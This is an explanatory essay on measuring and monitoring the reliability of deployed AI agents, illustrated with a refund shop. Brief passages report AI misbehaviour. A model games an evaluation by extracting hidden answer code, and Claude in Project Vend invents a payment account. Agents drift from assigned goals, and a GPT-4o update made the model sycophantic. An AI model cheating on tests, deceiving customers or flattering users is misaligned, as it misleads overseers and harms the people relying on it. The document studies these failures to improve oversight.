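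Rescaling keeps the order of the cases, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. It would make an overconfident flat agent well calibrated but no more useful for choosing which requests to review. A trained predictor can have nearly the same limitation. On the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Zhang and colleagues reduced the ECE from 0.66 for stated confidence to 0.03, while AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, AUROC rose more, from 0.66 to 0.75. Calibration error can mean little when a test is very hard. In an older result from Scale AI, OpenAI's o3 had a calibration error of 34% on Humanity's Last Exam, and random confidence figures would have given 36%. Most models got most questions wrong, so a model could reduce its calibration error just by lowering its confidence on every question.

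A model's internal states may predict whether an agent will succeed better than its token probabilities do. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained a predictor on the internal states of three small open models as they chose actions. On command-line, database and programming tasks, the predictor's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for token probabilities. A business that rents a closed model can't use this method because it has no access to the model's internal states.

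Developers can also train the agent to estimate its own chance of success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small open model at each step according to the Brier score of its confidence that the whole task would succeed. In a simulated household, the model's ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate. In a separate experiment on recorded runs from three environments, AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. However, a predictor that used only the step number and output length scored between 0.79 and 0.86 on the same runs, beating the trained confidence in two of the three environments. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) also found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The shop should therefore check how well the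 length of a run predicts mistakes before adopting a more elaborate method.

The trained agent was better at recognising tasks it would fail than at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Recognising such tasks would help the bundle-blind agent, which makes mistakes on only one kind of request, much more than the erratic agent.

Asking an agent to report its uncertainty in more detail during a run may also make it worse at its job. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), average success across five models and five benchmarks was 28.6% with the simplest form of confidence reporting and 27.0% with the most detailed. If the refund agent's success rate also fell by 1.6 percentage points, it would make 16 more mistakes a day and cost $800 more. GPT-5.1 remained overconfident with every method, and its ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

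### Putting a limit on the error rate

If new requests come from the same distribution as past ones, conformal prediction can guarantee a particular error rate on them, which good calibration on past requests does not. In its basic form, it produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%. For a refund request, the set might be "pay", "refuse" or both, and the agent would defer when it contained both.

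Conformal risk control, a later version of conformal prediction, limits an expected loss by adjusting a threshold. *CRC-Router* (2026) uses it in medical AI to decide which findings a system may accept and which it must pass to a person. The loss is a "wrong accept", a finding that the system accepts but gets wrong.

The refund shop could do the same with *n* past requests whose right answers it knows. It lowers the confidence threshold as far as it can while keeping

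(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *k* is the number of past requests that the agent would have decided alone and got wrong, and α is the limit. With 999 past requests and a limit of 2%, *k* can be at most 19. The added 1 covers the worst case, in which the agent also gets the next request wrong. Even then, only 20 of the 1,000 requests would be wrong accepts. If the new request is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, its chance of being one of them is at most 2%.

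Statisticians call this condition exchangeability. It means that every order of the requests is equally likely, so nothing distinguishes the new one from the old ones. The method makes no assumption about the model or the quality of its confidence scores, but the agent has to defer more requests when those scores are poor. An agent that is right 80% of the time and reports the same confidence on every request would have to defer all of them to stay within a 2% error limit.

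The guarantee limits errors to 2% of all requests, including those the agent defers. If the agent decides half of them, up to 4% of its own decisions can be wrong. The limit is also an average, so the agent can stay within it while getting far more than 2% of one kind of request wrong.

### When the cases change

The mix of customers' requests changes over time, so the requests are not exchangeable. Suppose that at the shop's chosen threshold, the agent wrongly decides 1% of requests about missing parcels, 4% of those about damaged goods and 5% of bundle returns. With the autumn mix of 70%, 20% and 10%, wrong accepts are 2.0% of requests. With the January mix of 40%, 25% and 35%, they are 3.15%, or about 32 a day. The guarantee therefore fails in January, even though the agent and the threshold have not changed.

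Requests can also depend on one another, as when a courier loses a van and 80 customers write in about it. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to the actions of an agent that operates a phone, and it lists this kind of dependence over time and changes in the mix of cases as known difficulties. The steps of a single run depend on one another even more closely.

The condition can fail even when the requests stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested models whose thresholds were set while each model answered alone. When the models could read other agents' answers and all of those answers were wrong, the share of prediction sets that contained the right answer fell from 90% to 74%. A shop that gave its refund agent notes from a second agent would therefore have to set the threshold again with the notes included.

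If only the mix of requests has changed, the shop can reweight its past requests. To match January, it would count each bundle return 3.5 times, each damaged-goods request 1.25 times and each missing-parcel request 0.57 times, then choose the threshold as before. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar method without fixed categories, giving more weight to past questions that are closer in meaning to the new ones. On multiple-choice questions from unfamiliar subjects, this kept the error rate closer to the target than the standard method did. Reweighting can't help if the shop changes its refund policy, because the recorded answers are then wrong for new requests.

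In that case the shop needs new labelled requests and a new threshold. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of risk control for agents' tool calls, found that a fixed threshold could exceed the permitted error rate after conditions changed, while a recalibrated one stayed within it. However, fixed thresholds also stayed within that rate in one test with unfamiliar tools.

Adaptive conformal inference makes the agent more cautious after each mistake and slightly less cautious after each correct decision, without waiting for a full recalibration. This keeps the long-run error rate near the target even as requests change. But the shop has to find out which decisions were wrong, and complaints are a biased guide because customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses them but seldom when it pays them too much. A threshold that responded only to complaints would therefore let the agent decide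 too many requests alone.

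## How errors accumulate over long tasks

A refund agent reaches each decision through several steps, and an error at any step can make the decision wrong. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being correct and the task needs every step to be correct, a task with *n* steps succeeds with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is 96% for a refund decision with four steps, 82% for a task with 20 steps and 37% for one with 100.

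This product rule assumes that steps fail independently. In practice, errors often share a cause, such as a policy the agent misread at the start, so they cluster in some runs. With a 1% error rate at each of 20 steps, the success rate could be as high as 99% if all the errors fell in the same runs, or as low as 80% if no run had more than one. The rule also assumes that the agent never recovers from an error, which can matter more than the assumption of independence.

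### Detecting and correcting errors

An agent that opens the wrong order may notice that the customer's name doesn't match and look again. Suppose it notices a share *d* of its errors and retries once each time. If a single attempt at a step goes right with probability *p*, the step now succeeds with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*)*dp*.

With *p* at 99%, this gives:

| Errors the agent notices | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
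|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 37% |
| Half | 90% | 60% |
| 90% | 98% | 90% |
| All | 99.8% | 99% |

An agent that notices 90% of its errors does about as well over 100 steps as an agent that notices half of its errors does over 20 steps. But agents often don't notice their errors at all, as in the tests by Xu and colleagues. Some steps, such as payments, are unsafe to retry, so a check is most useful just before them.

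### Time horizons

Agents divide work into steps differently, so counting steps is a poor way to compare them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures task length by the time a skilled person would need. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

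A 12-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times rather than one long task. The same applies to 1,000 refund requests if the agent starts afresh on each.

METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate, but METR's headline figure is normally the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

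Published 80% figures are less complete. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* noted in October 2026 that METR had given no 80% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, and no horizon at all for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates missing figures by extrapolating from a general index of model capability, and puts the 80% horizon for Google's agents at about six hours.

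All these figures are rough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and often had to estimate how long people would take to complete them. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. The November update added longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for those are also estimates.

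Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Cheating can also affect the results. METR's (2026) result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model exploited the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to Metavert, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had counted as successes.

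METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

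### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule for getting from one success rate to another. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however much of the task it has already done. This is the product rule with very small steps. Success then halves with each further half-life, as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample does. With *h* for the half-life, which is also the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length *t* is

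*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

When *S* is 0.8, *t* is *h* × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32*h*, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is 0.0145*h*, or about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 12-hour half-life would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under four hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes.

The model fitted METR's early data well, but Ord has since given it up. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which adds a parameter *k* for how the hazard changes:

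*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*).

If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant, and if *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports, every model had a *k* significantly below 1. The values clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. For a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the three values of *k* imply:

| | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Typical agent (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
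|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 24-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success on 48-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 34 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | half a second |

Agents therefore do better than the half-life model predicts on very long tasks, and worse on short ones. Newer models have a lower hazard at every length, but *k* has hardly changed, so the 99% horizon is still a tiny fraction of the 50% horizon.

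The bottom row is the least trustworthy. A skilled person who manages half of all 12-hour tasks can surely do more than half a second's work reliably, which suggests that the curve is inaccurate this far from the data. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it can give a 99% horizon 20 times longer. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily, so there may be no simple formula that fits the whole range.

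METR's curve compares short tasks with long ones and does not trace when in a run the agent goes wrong, so it does not show that an agent becomes safer the longer it runs. The hazard can fall because some tasks suit the agent better than others. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of failing in each hour of half its jobs and a 2% chance in each hour of the rest. In the first hour, 16% of all jobs fail. By the tenth hour, most of the surviving jobs are the easy kind, and only about 3% of all surviving jobs fail in that hour, although neither kind has become safer. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

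### Long tasks in real work

The best recent evidence from outside benchmarks comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often coding agents finish the company's own research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
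| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the hazard is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The October rate would then have fallen from 46% to 21%, and the March rate from 23% to 5%. Both fell much less, which is consistent with a hazard that falls as a task goes on. But staff may also choose which long tasks to hand over, which would raise the success rates in the lower row. The kind of task mattered at least as much as its length, with success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

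The tasks that agents can complete reliably appear to be much shorter in real work than benchmarks suggest. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, is about nine minutes for real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks staff assign may be impossible, and the extrapolations are not METR's own measurements. Even so, a company that used the benchmark curve to decide how long agents should run between checks would let them run far too long.

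### Agents that run a shop

Long tasks are often also hard, which makes it difficult to tell whether length itself causes failures. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) separates the two by giving agents a long task made of simple steps. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that broke down. In these runs, the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order, or fell into a loop of irrelevant actions from which it rarely recovered. The breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up, so a full context window was probably not the main cause. One false belief, such as that a delivery has arrived, can make every later step wrong, which is much worse than the independent errors assumed by the product rule.

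In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account it had made up. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the employee discount, it announced an end to discount codes, then started offering them again within days. In a second phase, with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, the business largely stopped losing money.

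Newer simulations are longer and more varied. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a second Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year, a version in which several agents compete, and a benchmark with up to four online stores that share a warehouse. It also points out that it is hard to tell from final profit why an agent did well or badly. A shop owner who checked only the year-end balance could miss a month in which the agent stopped ordering stock.

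### Losing sight of the goal

An agent can also drift from its original goal over a long run. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their initial instructions and then put them under pressure to pursue competing goals. All the models drifted to some degree, though the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text.

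*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the test with recent models, which had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Most now resisted direct pressure. But when they took over the task with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. At the refund shop, a cheap model might start refusing borderline claims to keep spending down. A better model that continued from its records might do the same, even though it would have applied the policy correctly from a fresh start.

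### How long to let an agent work before a check

The refund shop can avoid most of this by starting a new run for every request and giving the agent the policy each time. A longer run makes sense only if the agent needs to remember earlier cases, for instance to notice that two customers have claimed for the same parcel.

Suppose the shop does let one run work through the day's 1,000 requests. On each request there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent loses track of a rule. From then on it gets an extra 20% of requests wrong, at a cost of $10 per request, until somebody corrects it. A check, in which a reviewer reads the last ten decisions, costs $40. If the shop checks after every *n* requests and each check catches the problem, the cost per request is roughly

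*K*/*n* + *rcn*/2,

where *K* is the cost of a check, *r* the chance of a slip on each request and *c* the cost per request after a slip. The 2 is there because a slip happens, on average, halfway between checks. The total is lowest when

*n* = √(2*K*/*rc*),

which is 89 here. Checking every 90 requests costs about $890 a day, including the mistakes, while a single check at closing time costs about $3,700. A real reviewer would do slightly worse, because ten decisions would contain none of the extra mistakes about 11% of the time.

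Because of the square root, an agent that slips half as often should work only about 40% longer between checks. A doubling of METR's horizon is therefore a poor reason to double the interval, even if the improvement carries over fully to refunds. The formula also assumes that slips are equally likely throughout the run. If most slips in the shop's logs happen in the first 50 requests, the shop should check more often at the start and less often later. If slips become more common towards evening, it should end the run sooner.

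The reviewer should compare the decisions with the written policy, since the agent's own notes may already contain the mistake. After a failed check, the shop should start a new run from the policy without the old transcript, or the next agent may build on the same mistake.

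## How an agent's behaviour changes after deployment

Starting a fresh run for every refund request stops mistakes from carrying over between customers, but the agent's error rate can still change from month to month. After deployment, there can be drift in the requests, the right answers to them, the agent's environment (its tools, documents and memory), and the model itself. Tests before launch can't cover changes that come later. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists detecting drift among the open problems and describes best practice as still immature.

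### Changes in the requests and in the right answers

Let *x* be a request, including everything the agent can look up about it, and *y* the right decision. The cases an agent meets then follow a joint probability distribution with two parts:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y*|*x*).

P(*x*), the operational profile, describes how often each kind of request occurs. P(*y*|*x*) is the probability that decision *y* is right for request *x*.

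A holiday surge changes P(*x*), which is why the shop's error rate rose in January although the agent hadn't changed. A surge can also bring requests that the autumn log doesn't contain, such as people returning gifts without an order number. The shop has no failure rate for these requests, so it can't predict their effect by reweighting old results.

A new returns policy changes P(*y*|*x*). Suppose the shop shortens its return window from 30 days to 14 on 1 February. A customer who asks to return a lamp on day 20 is entitled to a refund on 31 January but not on 1 February, even if the two messages are identical. If 8% of requests arrive between day 15 and day 30 and the agent keeps applying the old rule, it wrongly refunds 80 customers a day, none of whom will complain, and this costs the shop $4,000 a day.

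P(*y*|*x*) can also change without any decision by the shop. Suppose 2% of customers who report a missing parcel despite a delivery photo are lying, so the agent pays every claim. Then the trick spreads online and the share rises to 20%. The requests look the same, but the chance that paying is wrong is now above 8%, the point at which a human review is worth its cost.

Whether the agent can follow a new policy depends on where it gets the rule. If it reads the current policy on every run, the policy is part of *x*, and a capable model can apply the new text. If the old 30-day rule still appears in an example in the prompt, or in notes the agent saved from earlier cases, the agent may keep using it. The shop may also update its website but forget to update the copy that the agent reads. In both cases the fault is in the text the agent reads, and a better model may not fix it.

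### A sepsis model in other hospitals

For the same reasons, a developer's test results can fail to hold for a customer, even on the first day of use. In a well-documented case that predates today's agents, Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC measures how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from those without it, and 0.5 is chance.

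*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. The model triggered alerts on 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552).

Much of the gap seems to come from how the outcome *y* was defined. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after doctors had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said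 that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that mattered to patients.

The patients also differed between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 11 sites and found a score of 0.65. In one of the pooled studies, the same model's score ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals.

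Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that hospitals train this version on their own records and that it uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in live use on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version.

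Each hospital still has to choose its own alert threshold. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37, so Michigan would miss more cases if it used Emory's threshold. Even at these local thresholds, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. All four health systems had first tuned the model to their own patients, so the study can't show how it performs without tuning. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

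Using a model can also change the data that people later use to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis counts only patients who received both. This could make the model look more accurate than it is, although sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels, which suggests the effect was small. The problem could be worse for the refund shop. If it counts every refusal that nobody appeals as correct, an agent that writes discouraging refusals will appear to improve.

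### The argument over GPT-4

Providers announce some model changes as new versions and make others without notice. In 2023, many ChatGPT users suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse without telling them. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. When asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 50% to 76% on the same task. GPT-4 also answered 98% of opinion-survey questions in March but 22% in June.

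Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that a model's behaviour can change without a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training that developers don't repeat. Later fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it affects which of those capabilities the model displays. The first draft of the study they were answering had tested only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", which they took to mean that both were guessing.

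The figures of 84% and 51% come from a later draft that used 500 primes and 500 composites. A model that always answered "prime" would score 50% on that test, so the March version must have done more than that. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, which rules out all but about one in 20 composites in the tested range. The March version could therefore have recognised easy composites, such as 9,175, and guessed "prime" for the rest. The June version had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning, even when prompted to. Its answers were worse on the mixed test, but that doesn't show that it had lost an ability.

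Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the distinction between a model's capability and its behaviour is of little help to a business that depends on the model's answers. The business's prompts may stop working even if the model could still do the job with different ones.

### What developers' own checks missed

Developers have since published accounts of changes that went wrong. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026).

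| Change | Began | Reversed or fixed | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update that increased flattery | 24 April 2025 | 28–29 April | about 5 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4–16 September | 30–42 |
| Corrupted Claude output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Fault in how Claude's software chose tokens | 25 August 2025 | 4–12 September | 10–18 |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
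| Claude Code's earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Length limit on Claude Code's replies | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

An OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model tried to please users, for example by validating their doubts or encouraging impulsive decisions. The update combined several training changes that each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before release, the model did well on standard tests and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but no test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user data. OpenAI recognised the problem within three days of starting the rollout.

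A shop that judged its refund agent by customers' ratings could make the same mistake, because customers like an agent that pays everyone.

Anthropic's 2025 problems came from the machines and software that ran the models. The first bug initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Users complained in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish those reports from the usual complaints and didn't investigate until late August. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

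The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third appeared when engineers removed a workaround they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault that occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups missed all three bugs. The benchmarks were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. On its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug.

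The first bug would have been very hard to notice at the refund shop. If it affected 0.8% of the shop's 1,000 daily requests and made an extra 20% of those eight decisions wrong, it would add 1.6 mistakes a day. The shop might usually make, say, 30 mistakes a day, varying by about five. If the bug affected 16% of requests, it would add 32 mistakes a day, enough to set off a statistical alarm.

The 2026 changes affected the scaffold of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but not the model or the service for outside developers. Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning because users faced long waits. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much faster responses, and it notified users in the product. Many disliked the trade-off, and Anthropic reversed the change after five weeks.

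The second change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour away. A bug deleted it on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic missed the bug in human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by its own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce internally. The third change told the agent to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of testing found no harm, but a broader evaluation later showed a 3% drop.

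The three changes reached different users at different times, so the result looked like a vague general decline. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic explained them. Anthropic had already dealt with two of the causes by 14 April, and it introduced the third on 16 April.

### When a better model makes things worse

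A new version of an agent can be more accurate on average and still make mistakes that the old one didn't. The right-to-wrong rate is the share of all requests that the old version decides correctly and the new one decides wrongly. The wrong-to-right rate is the reverse, and the change in accuracy is the wrong-to-right rate minus the right-to-wrong rate. A gain of two percentage points could come from correcting 2% of decisions and adding no new errors, or from correcting 10% and adding new errors in 8%.

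Suppose the refund shop sends its 100 daily bundle returns to a person because the agent is bad at them, and lets the agent decide the other 900 requests. It then tests a new version on all 1,000:

| | Old version wrong | New version wrong | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 other requests | 27 | 45 | 27 | 9 |
| 100 bundle returns | 40 | 5 | 2 | 37 |
| **All requests** | **67** | **50** | **29** | **46** |

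Accuracy rises from 93.3% to 95.0%, but the improvement is all in the bundle returns, which the agent doesn't decide. With the old version, the shop pays $400 a day for reviews and $1,350 for mistakes, or $1,750 in total. With the new one, the total is $2,650. If the shop let the new version decide the bundles too, it would still pay $2,500.

Upgrading a model sometimes breaks the software around it. When Chen and colleagues removed any text surrounding GPT-4's code, the code passed the tests on 52% of programming problems in March 2023 and 70% in June. But the June version usually added formatting marks around the code, although the prompt had asked for code only. If a program had run the model's output directly, the success rate would have fallen from 52% to 10%. At the refund shop, a new version could decide every claim correctly, but the payments would all fail if it wrote "$38.00" where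 the payment system expected "38.00".

On a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of all answers therefore went from right to wrong, depending on how many of the other changes corrected a mistake and how many replaced one wrong answer with another.

Some of the changed answers reflect the usual variation between runs. On the opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between versions, but only 2.8% to 7.0% changed when Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice.

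### Pinning a version and losing it

Many providers let customers pin a version, which means requesting a dated copy of a model instead of whichever copy is current. The shop then chooses when to upgrade and can test the new version first. It should also keep dated copies of its own prompts, tool descriptions and policy documents so that it can undo changes to them.

An agent's behaviour can change even when its model is pinned. Bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded the answers of named models that customers believed were unchanged. Changes to the supplier's scaffold can also affect customers who rent a complete agent, as happened with Claude Code. Behaviour can also change because customers send different requests.

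Providers also retire old versions, so users who depend on them must upgrade by a deadline. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept its dated copies for only a few months, which forced developers to update regularly. A shop that puts off testing the new version until the last week may have to choose between an agent with new faults and no agent. It could avoid the deadline by running an open model on its own machines, but would then have to maintain them.

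### Detecting a changed model from its outputs

A customer who rents a model usually sees only its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could exploit this by secretly serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Customers can test for a change by collecting answers to the same prompts at two times, or from two providers, and checking whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

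Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. If the model hasn't changed, an old answer should resemble a new answer to the same prompt about as closely as it resembles another old one. The test statistic is

average match among old answers + average match among new answers − 2 × average match between old and new.

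Suppose two old answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two new ones also match at 12, and an old and a new one match at 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether 6 is unusually large, the tester shuffles the old and new labels many times and recalculates the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the tester concludes that the two sets differ.

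With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressing the model to save memory or adding a hidden watermark. Gao and colleagues then compared 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the versions Meta had published, and found that eleven differed. Some differed from the original more than an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

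*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running model equality testing every hour would cost $146 a year for one model at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with 14 cents for the paper's own method. That method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens. Those probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages. In tests on small open models, it detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 services every hour for over four months. At the six providers with the highest rates of change, they found 36 likely changes, or 0.8 to 2.2 a year per service. The main limitation is that the method needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large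 marketplace for models, returned them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model using only its answers. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. At a temperature of 1, a small change that puts one token slightly ahead might move its probability from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the same change moves it to 99.995%. If the token used to appear half the time and now appears ten times in a row, the model has almost certainly changed.

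To find such prompts, the tester sends many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those whose answers differ. This takes fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial services. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest test that uses only answers, but it requires a low temperature, which not every provider allows.

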